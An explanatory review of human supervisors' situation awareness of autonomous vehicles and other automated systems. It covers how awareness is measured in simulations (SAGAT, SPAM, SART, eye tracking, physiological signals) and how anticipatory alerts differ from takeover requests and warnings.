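# Situation awareness and alert design for human supervisors of autonomous systems

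## The supervisor's task, situation awareness and alerts

Many systems now run by themselves most of the time and need a person only occasionally. Examples include aircraft on autopilot, chemical plants, drones, driverless taxis and software agents. A supervisor watches such a system, on board or remotely, and steps in when needed. To do this she needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Alerts are signals that direct her attention to something she might otherwise miss or notice too late. Research on supervision, situation awareness and alerts began in aviation and industrial process control, and much of the new research is on self-driving cars.

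Take a remote monitor who watches seven self-driving cars on one screen. Each car has its own tile with a forward video, a small map and a line of text giving the next planned manoeuvre. She has no steering wheel. For most of an hour nothing on the screen needs her. Then car five stops behind a white delivery van, and stays there. She has to notice that one tile has stopped changing while six others still move. She has to decide whether the car will get out of this alone, whether it needs advice, or whether someone should go to the spot. Then she has to act, perhaps by approving a path around the van or by ordering the car to pull over. (Seven is an invented number, chosen to be more than anyone can look at simultaneously.)

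### Watching instead of driving

A driver learns the state of her car by driving it, because the small steering corrections she constantly makes test her picture of the road. Someone monitoring an autonomous system gets no such feedback. She must choose which tile on her display to look at, and while she looks at one she may miss changes in the others. She spends most of her time sampling the tiles, and occasionally has to make a decision with very little time to prepare.

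In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is harder than it looks. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the hardest cases to the operator. Automation also deprives the operator of the practice that would maintain her skill, and of up-to-date knowledge of the plant. An operator who has controlled a plant by hand for an hour knows which way the temperatures have been drifting, while one who steps in when a fault occurs must first work that out. People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even motivated observers could not keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour over a display where little happened. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, where people almost never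 act, may need the most spending on training.

Later researchers named the resulting handicap the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found a similar trade-off across tasks, in which more automation improved routine performance but worsened both awareness and performance after a failure. The problem affects conscientious monitors too, though complacency can make it worse.

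### Who supervises, and from where

The driver of a partly automated car sits behind the wheel and must watch the road while the car steers. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for private owners still requires this constant supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the robotaxi industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At the next level of automation, level 3 on the industry's scale of zero to five, the driver may look away until she gets a takeover request, a signal that she must take control now. From level 4 upwards, the vehicle must reach a safe state without her.

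An on-board safety driver has the same controls within reach, but her employer pays her to watch a vehicle that is meant to eventually drive without her. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, described how one such operator trained for Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. Riding in the passenger seat, she felt insecure as she watched her coach sit at the wheel without holding it.

In *You, Me, and the AV* (2025), Tener, Lanir and Boker distinguish three activities for people outside the vehicle. In remote monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles. In remote assistance, she gives high-level guidance, such as a path around an obstacle, and the vehicle carries it out. In remote driving, she steers, brakes and accelerates over a network link. Tener and colleagues consider remote driving very challenging because of transmission delay, missing physical sensation, impaired awareness and mental load, and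 they see assistance as a way to ease some of these problems. The woman with the seven tiles combines monitoring with assistance.

Companies have chosen differently among these. After rides in early 2025, Bryant Walker Smith reported in *Comparing Robotaxis* (2025) that Baidu's service in Wuhan used remote drivers with vehicle-like controls, while Waymo's in San Francisco used remote assistants. The fullest disclosures came a year later, when Senator Markey put 14 questions to seven American operators. The companies' replies (2026) give the following details of staff roles and numbers.

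| Company | What remote staff may do | What it disclosed about staffing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Advise when the vehicle sends a request | About 70 agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Two centres, no headcount |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet; advise on request | Several centres, no headcount |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise on request | Two sites, 12-hour shifts, no headcount |
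| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | One site, "a relatively small number" of staff |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | One centre, no headcount |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Centres in the United States, no headcount |

Waymo's figures work out at roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but Waymo wrote that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a common pool. Most requests lapse because the vehicle resolves the situation itself before anyone answers. Not every car in the fleet is on the road at a given moment. Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, and none of the other six companies published one. All seven also declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, as the senator's office complained, and without that number a ratio would be a poor measure of workload.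 This report's only figure for China is second-hand, from a 2026 Human Progress commentary on Waymo's figures. It put the old regulatory requirement, since loosened, at roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles.

These arrangements also affect which of Bainbridge's concerns apply. The half-hour limit on vigilance concerns people who watch a display on which little happens, so it applies far more to a monitor than to an agent who works through a queue. Her point that people are left with the tasks designers could not automate applies to both. Motional wrote that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. The vehicles can now get around most of these, and the share has fallen to about 6 per cent. The remaining cases are presumably odder and harder to train staff for.

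Sudden demand is a problem for either kind of job. If each of the seven cars needs the monitor 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need her at once less than 1 per cent of the time. The calculation no longer holds when a single event affects all the cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and in some cases added to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing, at least three Waymo vehicles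 hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about outages so that they would need fewer confirmations. Zoox said in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are, and takes robotaxis out of service or calls in more people when the load grows too high.

### The three levels of situation awareness

Endsley developed the most cited account of situation awareness from work with military pilots. She divided situation awareness into three levels, and the van in front of car five can illustrate each.

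Level 1, perception, is registering the relevant elements. The monitor sees the van, its flashing hazard lights, an empty driver's seat, and a cyclist coming up on the left. Level 2, comprehension, is understanding what these elements mean together. She realizes that the van's driver has gone to deliver a parcel, so the van is not waiting in traffic and the car will stand there until he returns. Level 3, projection, is predicting what will happen next. If the car pulls out now, it will cross the cyclist's path, and if it waits another minute, the queue behind it will reach the junction.

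A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing the hazard lights but still thinking the van is part of a queue. Real incidents seldom show which level failed. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant had given incorrect information. The assistant may have overlooked the sign, seen an outdated picture, or seen the sign and misjudged it, and each of these problems would need a different fix. The case also counts against the companies' assurance that their software rejects unsafe advice, though one incident doesn't show how often it fails to do so.

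Awareness is easily confused with attention, workload, trust and mental models. Attention is where the monitor directs her looking and thinking, and awareness is the understanding she gets from it. She can stare at tile five and never realise that the van is parked. Workload is how much of her capacity the task takes up. It can be low while awareness is low too, as in the forty-fifth minute of a quiet hour. Trust is her willingness to depend on the cars, which may be high because she knows little about what they are doing. A mental model is her lasting knowledge of how traffic and these vehicles behave. She uses it to build awareness of the present, but it can also lead her to fill gaps with things that never happened. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which one participant, describing a driving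 video, mentioned indicating before passing another vehicle. The video could not have shown this, and he supplied it because drivers ought to indicate there.

(Some researchers doubt that awareness comes in levels at all and describe a cycle instead, a dispute that matters mostly for measurement.)

Besides being aware of the surroundings, a supervisor needs to know what the machine has detected, what mode it is in and what it will do next. Suppose the software in car five has classified the van as a vehicle in a queue and therefore plans to wait. The video doesn't show this, so the monitor could understand the street perfectly and still expect the car to pull out at any moment. Smith encountered a mild version of this problem when he rode in Baidu's cars. He had a full view of the road, but could only suspect from the driving style that a remote human had taken over in some stretches.

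Some operators try to show supervisors what the machine is doing. Zoox wrote that its remote staff can see what the driving system detects and the actions it intends to take, and Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan along with a request. This helps with errors that appear in the plan, but an object that the sensors never registered will be missing from both the plan and the display. The distinction between visible and hidden events therefore matters a great deal for alerts. The supervisor can see the source of a visible event, such as the cyclist, as it develops, while the source of a hidden event is out of sight or inside the machine until it takes effect.

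### What a remote supervisor lacks

Even when an event is visible, a remote supervisor is worse off than a passenger in the car would be. Mutzenich and colleagues note that she sees only what fits on the screen, has to judge depth from cues in a flat image, and has none of the sensations of being in the vehicle. The signal may also degrade. She often joins mid-scene, after an alert, and has to work out what is happening from scratch before she can judge anything.

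That last factor may be the largest one in remote assistance. Waymo's median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, but the whole exchange, including the time an agent takes to review the scene and answer, takes seconds. Most of that time must be spent on people looking and understanding, or on waiting for someone to be free. The senator's office focuses on transmission delay, which matters more in remote driving, where the office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous.

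More camera views do not necessarily improve situation awareness. In her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested whether a rear-view feed improved awareness of a remote scene and found that people did worse with it. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) point out in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* that the usual driver's-eye video hides some objects and distorts distances. They had 37 people assist a simulated vehicle at a busy junction from three perspectives. Perspective changed how long decisions took, but the best view depended heavily on the scenario.

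In a 2021 study, Mutzenich and colleagues examined what people notice in a remote scene when nobody tells them what to look for. Ten ordinary British drivers, recruited online, watched eight silent videos filmed from a moving car. When each video stopped, they said aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The researchers split the answers into items and sorted these into six themes for comprehension and four for prediction. They preferred "prediction" to Endsley's term "projection" because ordinary drivers guess what will happen, whereas pilots calculate it. Agreement between the two coders was poor at first and exceeded 80 per cent only after the team tightened its rules and retrained them both.

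One of the six comprehension themes, "anticipatory hazards", covers remarks about keeping a distance from other vehicles, or about watching what they do before pulling out at a roundabout. Despite its name, it falls under comprehension because of the coding rules, which put statements about future actions under prediction, even when they answered the first question, but only if they were in the future tense. A driver who says that she is keeping well back is describing what she is doing now, and her caution about a future hazard is part of how she understands the present situation. Prediction has a separate theme, "impending hazards", for statements that something may happen, such as a pedestrian stepping out, or that nothing will.

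The boundary between the levels is therefore partly grammatical, and Mutzenich and colleagues concluded that people combine comprehension and prediction as they go. In Mutzenich's later questionnaire-based measure, anticipatory hazards formed one of four factors, alongside spatial and environmental awareness, driving actions and other road users. The earlier study had ten drivers and no comparison group inside a real car, so it cannot show how large the remote handicap is. It does suggest that, in the example of the monitor and the van, being ready for the cyclist is part of seeing the scene properly, and that a signal prompting readiness could improve her understanding as well as her forecasts.

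### Alerts, compliance and reliance

A takeover request requires immediate action, whereas an anticipatory alert gives the supervisor time to look, understand and prepare before an event needs action. For example, once a stationary vehicle has blocked the car's lane for ten seconds, the system might sound a tone and show a yellow frame around tile five on the monitor's screen, well before the queue behind reaches the junction.

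Any such alert depends on a detector, which can be right in two ways (a hit or a correct rejection) and wrong in two ways (a miss or a false alarm). These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s.

| | Lane is blocked | Lane is clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

If the van's driver comes back two seconds after the tone and drives off, the alert was still a hit, because the lane was blocked. It was also an unnecessary alert, meaning that a real risk justified it but no event followed. To the monitor, this may feel the same as a false alarm, but the engineer who has to fix the detector needs to distinguish the two.

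For a given detector, reducing misses increases false alarms. If the tone sounds on weaker evidence of a blocked lane, it will catch more parked vans, but it will also sound for more shadows and vans in the next lane. Requiring stronger evidence reduces these false alarms but misses more parked vans. No setting removes both errors, and some misses happen at any setting. If the software mistakes the parked van for part of a queue, and the detector uses the same classification, car five will wait and the tone will stay off. This is a silent failure, an automation error that triggers no alert.

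In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can depend on an alert. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds. For example, the monitor looks at tile five when its frame turns yellow. Reliance means holding back when the alert is silent. If no frame is yellow, she leaves the tiles alone and writes up her last report. A person can be high in one and low in the other. A monitor who answers every tone but also scans all seven tiles between tones is high in compliance and low in reliance.

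Reliance depends on the job as well as the person. Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will, and Waymo's agents see a vehicle only when it has sent a request. Both companies designed the work so that these staff rely entirely on the vehicle to request help. If a car makes a mistake without sending a request, only its own software can catch it. The monitor with seven tiles might notice such a mistake if she is looking at the right tile.

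## How situation awareness is measured in simulations

An observer watching a supervisor's seven-tile monitor could not tell whether she has understood that the van ahead of car five is parked. To find out, a researcher can question her, ask her to rate her own awareness, or infer what she knows from her eyes, brain activity and actions. This is far easier in a simulation than on a real street, because the simulator logs every vehicle's position and every car's plan at each moment, so the researcher can compare her answers with the true ones.

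Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, counted 2,860 empirical studies from 1975 to 2024, including 600 on driving, the largest field. For aviation, they list three main ways to measure awareness: questions while the simulation is frozen, questions while the task runs, and ratings after it ends. The best-known examples are SAGAT, SPAM and SART, respectively.

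### Freezing the simulation: SAGAT

Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, SAGAT, in 1988. The researcher starts with a task analysis, listing the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on. For example, one of the monitor's goals is to keep every car moving safely. To do that, she must decide whether car five needs help, which requires knowing how long it has stood still, what the van is doing and who is nearby. Each of these items can become a question, or query.

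The queries should cover all three levels of awareness. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, give examples from a simulated cockpit task that includes managing fuel. (The Endsley here is Tristan, not Mica.) A perception query asks whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension query asks whether the fuel in a tank is rising, which a participant can answer only if she knows which pumps feed the tank, which drain it and which are running. A projection query asks whether the tank will break its limit within 30 seconds if nobody touches the pumps. The query includes that condition because the participant may well fix the problem once the simulation restarts, which would make her correct forecast look wrong in the log.

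The simulation freezes at moments the participant cannot predict, and the displays go blank so that she cannot look up the answers to the questions that follow. Smith and colleagues split a 24-minute session into twelve stretches of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, each ending in a freeze. At every freeze they asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each level of situation awareness. They stopped at 18 because they feared that a longer quiz would start to test long-term memory.

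Afterwards the researcher scores each answer against the log. Suppose the simulation freezes while car five is stopped behind the van, and the monitor answers eight invented queries as follows.

| Level | Query | Her answer | Simulator's log | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Which car is standing behind another vehicle? | Five | Five | 1 |
| 1 | On which side of car five is the cyclist? | Left | Left | 1 |
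| 1 | How many cars have passengers? | Three | Four | 0 |
| 2 | Is the van parked or queueing? | Parked | Parked | 1 |
| 2 | Why has car two stopped? | Red light | Passenger getting out | 0 |
| 3 | If car five pulled out now, would it cross the cyclist's path? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | If nobody intervenes, will car five move within 30 seconds? | No | No | 1 |
| 3 | Which car will reach a junction next? | Three | Six | 0 |

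She scores two out of three for perception, one out of two for comprehension and two out of three for projection, a total of five out of eight. The total does not show the most useful result, which is that she earned all five points on questions about car five and none on questions about the other cars. A researcher who had asked only about car five would have given her full marks.

Scores also need a correction for guessing and difficulty. Participants in the cockpit study averaged 4.87 right answers out of six, but guessing alone would average three, so most of the useful range lies in the top half of the scale. Smith and colleagues adjusted for easy queries by subtracting from each mark the share of people who had answered that query correctly. If 90 per cent got it right, a right answer scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored −0.9. They also averaged each person's scores over three successive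 freezes, because a few yes-or-no answers give a noisy measure.

SAGAT has two drawbacks. It interrupts the task, 12 times in 24 minutes in this case, and it tests what people can remember while the screens are blank. Someone monitoring the cars may not remember car three's next planned manoeuvre but still know exactly where on the tile to read it.

### Asking while the task runs: SPAM

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) addresses the second drawback. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, argue that good awareness sometimes means knowing where to find information. An air traffic controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign as long as she can find it when she has to speak to the pilot. In SPAM, the simulation therefore keeps running and the displays stay on.

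In SPAM, the researcher first sends a ready prompt, which the operator accepts when she has a moment. The delay before she accepts is a rough measure of workload. The researcher then asks the question, and the delay before she answers measures awareness. Suppose the monitor accepts after 3.2 seconds. Asked whether the van is parked, she answers "yes" in 1.4 seconds because she already knew. Asked which car will reach a junction next, she takes 6.1 seconds to compare seven small maps and answers correctly. She got no credit for that query under SAGAT, but SPAM records that she can find the answer, though slowly. If another layout cut the average time for the same question to four seconds without more errors, it would have made the information easier to access. The researcher must report accuracy alongside the times, since anyone can answer quickly by guessing.

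Durso and colleagues tried the method on twelve air traffic control instructors who averaged nearly 19 years' experience. The ready prompt was a ringing telephone. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick it up and another four to answer the question.

Letting people choose when to take a question biases the sample. The monitor will accept a question when the tiles show no trouble and put it off when two cars are in trouble, so the moments that matter most are sampled late or not at all. The delay before they answer is also hard to interpret. The controllers who took longest to answer the telephone had caught more planted errors in an earlier scenario, possibly because they were reluctant to let a call distract them.

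It would be a worse problem if the questions changed the work. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Zhang (2016) found that, even with the ready signal, air traffic control students performed worse just after a SPAM question than just before it, and worse than over the same periods without questions.

*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes a more direct test. Fifty psychology students with no experience of air traffic control ran two 16-minute scenarios on a radar simulator. In the first, a researcher telephoned four of the five groups every two minutes with three yes-or-no questions. Three of these groups were asked only about perception, comprehension or projection, and the fourth got a mixture. The group without calls had the fewest conflicts, meaning aircraft closer together than the rules allow, and the projection group had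 the most. In the second scenario everyone received the mixed questions, and the groups no longer differed reliably in conflicts. Practice with projection questions had not made people better at managing the traffic, and the projection group still answered more slowly than most of the others.

On this evidence, SPAM questions interfere with the task while people answer them but have little lasting effect. The researchers take the small lasting effect as support for using the method. That seems fair for comparing two displays when both groups get the same questions. It is less reassuring for research on alerts, because the interference was worst for questions about the future, which an anticipatory alert should help people answer. The participants were also novices who could predict every call. The awareness of the group that received no calls is unknown for the first scenario, because measuring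 it would have required asking them questions.

In 2021 Mica Endsley published a meta-analysis of 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or similar measures. She concluded that SAGAT detects differences between designs and predicts performance across many kinds of work, and that the evidence does not support the concerns about freezes and memory. She found SPAM less sensitive and more intrusive, with a sampling bias because operators can postpone questions. Endsley devised SAGAT, so she has a stake in the comparison, but Zhang's thesis and the 2026 experiment support her finding on intrusiveness. However, Strybel et al. cite a finding by Durso's group that SPAM response times predicted novice controllers' performance even after accounting for differences in their cognitive skills.

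### Rating oneself: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, which the British researcher Richard Taylor developed with aircrew around 1990, needs neither a log nor a freeze. After the task, people rate three things. Demand is how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. Supply is how alert and concentrated they were and how much capacity they had to spare. Understanding is how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. The score is

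awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

For example, two monitors watch the scene with the van and then rate each quantity from 1 to 7. The first noticed the cyclist and worried about him. She gives understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 5, so she scores 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. The second never saw the cyclist and thought the van was part of a queue, so the scene seemed easy to her. She gives understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 5, and scores 6 − (2 − 5) = 9, five points more than the first monitor, even though she was less aware of the situation.

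The example is invented, but it illustrates two real faults in SART. People cannot lower their ratings for something they do not know they missed. The formula also subtracts demand, so a scene that looks easy produces a high score regardless of what the person knows. A 2021 analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators found that the demand and supply ratings correlated with workload ratings, and that only the understanding ratings were distinct. In 1998 Endsley and colleagues compared SART with SAGAT and found that SART scores were more closely related to people's confidence than to the accuracy of their knowledge.

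Durso and colleagues' study of twelve controllers provides some evidence that self-rated understanding is a poor guide to performance. The controllers rated their "understanding" and "situational awareness" separately, but the two ratings were closely correlated (0.88). An expert also counted the control actions each controller still had to take at the end of a scenario, as a measure of how efficiently the controller had moved the traffic. Controllers who rated their understanding higher tended to have more actions left.

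### A vibrating vest and dark screens

SART is still in use, but *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a SART result that is hard to accept as it stands. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles then converged on it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, arriving in a little over three seconds. The car had eight other vehicles around it at street level, and the drone had fourteen at three altitudes.

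In some trials participants had only the screens, which showed four camera views. In others they also wore a vest with 40 small motors, which showed the direction of each approaching vehicle by vibrating at a corresponding spot. In the remaining trials they wore the vest with the screens off. They filled in SART after every trial, rating ten items on a ten-point scale. The last three columns of the table give the average rating per item in the drone trials.

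| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Demand, drone | Supply, drone | Understanding, drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 |

People rated their awareness higher with the screens off than with the screens alone, and the difference was statistically significant when data from the two kinds of vehicle were combined. Workload ratings did not differ between displays. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

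Much of the vest's apparent advantage in awareness came from people finding the situation simpler, which is unsurprising because the vest alone gave them only a tone and up to three taps on the body. SART here has three items each for demand and understanding and four for supply, so the advantage can be divided among these components. In the drone trials, the vest alone beat the screens alone by 5.5 points, of which about 3.3 came from lower demand, 2.0 from higher understanding and 0.3 from supply. In the car trials, too, more than half of the gain came from lower demand. These figures only describe the averages. Neither the effect of the display on demand nor the gap in understanding between vest and screens was statistically reliable by itself.

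A more charitable reading is that the vest really did tell people more about the one thing they had to report. It vibrated only for approaching vehicles and never made a mistake, so it gave its wearers the answer, whereas people using the screens had to pick out up to three moving drones among fourteen. After each trial, participants stated aloud the number, positions and order of the hazards. Checking these statements against the simulator's log could have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy.

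If a self-rating can rise when the screens go dark, it measures how well a person thinks her picture of the situation fits the task she believes she has. With the screens off, she could not see the street, so it gave her no reason to feel unsure. Someone relying on the vest would not have known if a pedestrian had stepped out, and would not have rated herself any lower. Such ratings can still be useful, because a supervisor who is confident and wrong is less likely to check than one who is unsure. A designer could therefore learn something from the gap between a SART rating and a SAGAT score that neither gives alone.

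### Planted events and eye movements

Researchers can also put a problem into the simulation and see whether the participant notices it. In a study by Durso and colleagues, actors playing pilots repeated instructions wrongly or ignored them, and a confederate at the next desk entered a wrong route. The researchers scored four such errors per scenario. Experienced controllers caught 50 per cent of them when working alone and 54 per cent with the assistant. For car five, the equivalent would be to park a van in its way and time how long the monitor takes to react.

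Counting how many planted problems a person catches comes closest to what an employer cares about, but it covers only the problems somebody thought to plant, and it does not show why a person missed one. Planting many errors to get more data also makes a rare event common. For the twelve controllers, scores on SAGAT, SPAM and SART did not predict how many errors they caught when they worked alone. A real relation could easily have gone undetected with only four errors and twelve people, and the queries and the errors came from different scenarios. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a good score on one method implies a good score on another.

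Eye trackers record where a person looks without asking her any questions. Researchers often summarise the recording as gaze entropy, which measures how evenly she divides her looking time among a set of areas. If p is the share of time spent on each area, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all areas. A monitor who divides her time equally between seven tiles has an entropy of 2.8 bits. If she spends 70 per cent of it on tile five and 5 per cent on each of the others, the entropy is about 1.7 bits. Which pattern is better depends on what the cars are doing. While car five is waiting next to a cyclist, for example, she should look mostly at tile five.

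Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, tested the measure on 48 drivers in a simulated level 3 car. Each driver went through eight takeovers, with a hazard appearing a few seconds after the takeover alert, and answered two SAGAT-style questions at the end of each. Entropy was reliably related to the score only in the last stretch, after the driver had perceived the hazard. There it explained 95 per cent of the variance, but that figure is misleading because Ding and colleagues fitted the line to just five points, one for each possible score. By their equation, entropy differs by only about 0.1 between the worst score and the best, although six gaze areas allow values up to 2.6. Because the relation appears only after the driver has perceived the hazard, the measure would also come too late to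 trigger an alert about it.

### Signals from the brain and body

Two 2025 studies tried to estimate SAGAT scores from sensor data, so that a system might one day track a supervisor's awareness without interrupting her. Both used the same set of simulated cockpit tasks and recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) and near-infrared spectroscopy. EEG measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while near-infrared spectroscopy uses light to estimate the oxygen level of blood in the outer brain.

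In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Mica Endsley, recorded EEG from 29 people and near-infrared signals from 24. An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the team controlled for workload, task difficulty and performance. The near-infrared signal did not correlate with the scores. The most important result for supervisors is that participants scored about half as much on SAGAT when they only monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves, which illustrates the out-of-the-loop problem. EEG distinguished the two conditions with 76 per cent accuracy.

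Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor: EEG, near-infrared, eye tracking, heart, breathing and skin conductance. They trained a statistical model on part of the data and used it to predict scores left out of training. They measured its performance as the share of the variation in those scores that it explained, where zero is no better than always guessing the average. Combining all six sensors gave 0.41 for total awareness. EEG and eye tracking alone gave 0.48 (excluding one participant who had lost data from both), so most of the other equipment added little. As a check, the team shuffled the scores 50 times and retrained the models, and none of these versions did as well. Comprehension was hard to predict; the simplest model got 0.00 for it, though the combined one reached 0.29.

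The shuffling shows that the sensors carried real information about the scores, but not that the method would work on a new supervisor. Every participant contributed data to both training and testing, so a model could predict better by recognising whose signals it had. Because each score was an average over three freezes, neighbouring scores also shared some answers. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough yet for intervening in real time, and note that wet electrodes take a long time to apply and are sensitive to movement. A more basic limit is that a model trained on SAGAT scores can at best reproduce them, so it might detect that the monitor's awareness is low but not that she has overlooked the cyclist.

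### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it disturbs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT | Stops the work, and may teach people what to watch for | Whatever happens between freezes, and knowing where to look |
| SPAM | Adds questions to the work | Moments too busy for a question |
| SART | Nothing until the task is over | Anything the person does not know she missed |
| Planted events | Makes rare problems more common | Why a person failed to notice |
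| Eye tracking | Little, apart from the glasses | Whether she understood what she saw |
| Brain and body signals | Long preparation and limited movement | What the person actually knows |

For a test of an anticipatory alert, SAGAT queries seem the best starting point because they can show which facts the alert brought to the supervisor's attention and which it crowded out. Planted events complement the queries by showing whether the supervisor acted on what she noticed. A SART rating takes little effort to collect, so it is worth including as long as nobody treats it as a measure of knowledge.

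### Does the concept explain anything?

Some researchers think the problem is the concept of situation awareness, not how it is measured. John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept invites circular reasoning. An investigator infers from an operator's wrong action that she lost awareness, then uses the loss of awareness to explain the action. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004, calling situation awareness a folk model, an everyday label that takes the place of an explanation and is too loose for any evidence to refute. In the case of the Waymo vehicle that passed the school bus, saying that the remote assistant lacked awareness of the stop sign adds nothing to the fact that the assistant gave the wrong information.

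Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it separately. A monitor may know what car five is about to do and still press the wrong button, or may press the right one by luck. The concept also yields predictions that could prove false, for example that people will respond more slowly when automation that lowers their awareness fails.

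This reply to the circularity objection works for experiments in which the researcher measures awareness before performance, but not for accident reports that infer the loss of awareness from the accident. For those reports, the objection seems to me correct only if there is no independent record of what the operator knew.

Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues examined how well situation awareness predicts performance in a 2022 meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers. The average relation was positive but modest, and it varied widely across effects. This relation is too weak for awareness to be just another name for good performance. It also means that a low awareness score is a poor explanation of any particular failure.

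Some of the variation may come from which questions researchers ask. Among the twelve controllers, those who correctly answered more SAGAT queries about the future had fewer actions left at the end, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more. The four controllers who did well on the present and badly on the future left 24 actions on average, and the two with the opposite profile left eight. These groups are tiny, and Durso and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a quiz only about the present would rank controllers in the wrong order on this measure.

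Neville Stanton and colleagues raised a different objection in 2006. They argued that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines, so testing one person misses most of it. For example, the software in car five holds the planned path, while the monitor knows that the van is parked. In their view, what matters is whether each piece of information reaches whoever needs it. Endsley answered in 2015 that only people understand the information that displays and databases hold, and that a team does well when each member knows what their own job requires. Both usages are still current, and Fang and colleagues write of awareness in individuals, whether human or machine, as well as in teams and mixed systems.

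The meta-analysis cannot settle this dispute, because one person's score would predict the outcome only weakly if awareness is spread over a system or if the queries are noisy. The disagreement matters less for alert design than it seems. An alert moves information from the machine to a person, as Stanton would stress, and researchers can use SAGAT to check whether the person received it.

### What a score can support

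Suppose twenty supervisors answer 70 per cent of a published list of queries correctly with one alert design, and another twenty answer 55 per cent correctly with a second design. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the first design kept people better informed about the items on that list, in that simulation. Because the list is published, anyone can check whether it leaves out something important, such as a cyclist.

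The score does not measure whether a monitor would act in time. She may correctly predict that car five will cut across the cyclist and still spend the remaining two seconds looking for the stop button. To find out whether she would act in time, the researcher has to let the simulation continue and time her response.

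## What an anticipatory alert is and how early it must come

An anticipatory alert leaves the supervisor time to look, understand and prepare. Whether an alert does this depends on the event. A tone about car five, still stuck behind the delivery van, may be early for the queue building up behind the car but late for the cyclist already alongside. To judge an alert, one must therefore first name the event and the last moment when action would still help. The lead time is the time between the alert and that moment.

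Several other signals resemble anticipatory alerts and may even appear on the same screen.

| Signal | When it comes | What the supervisor has to do | Example with car five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipatory alert | Before the event needs action | Look, work out what is happening, get ready | A yellow frame while the queue is still short |
| Takeover request | When the automation needs a human in control | Take control now | A message that the software has given up and she must direct the car |
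| Collision warning | In the last seconds before an impact | Stop the car at once | An alarm as the car pulls out towards the cyclist |
| Status display | All the time | Nothing in particular | A line of text reading "waiting behind vehicle" |
| Explanation | After the event | Nothing, except learn from it | A note that the car braked for the cyclist |

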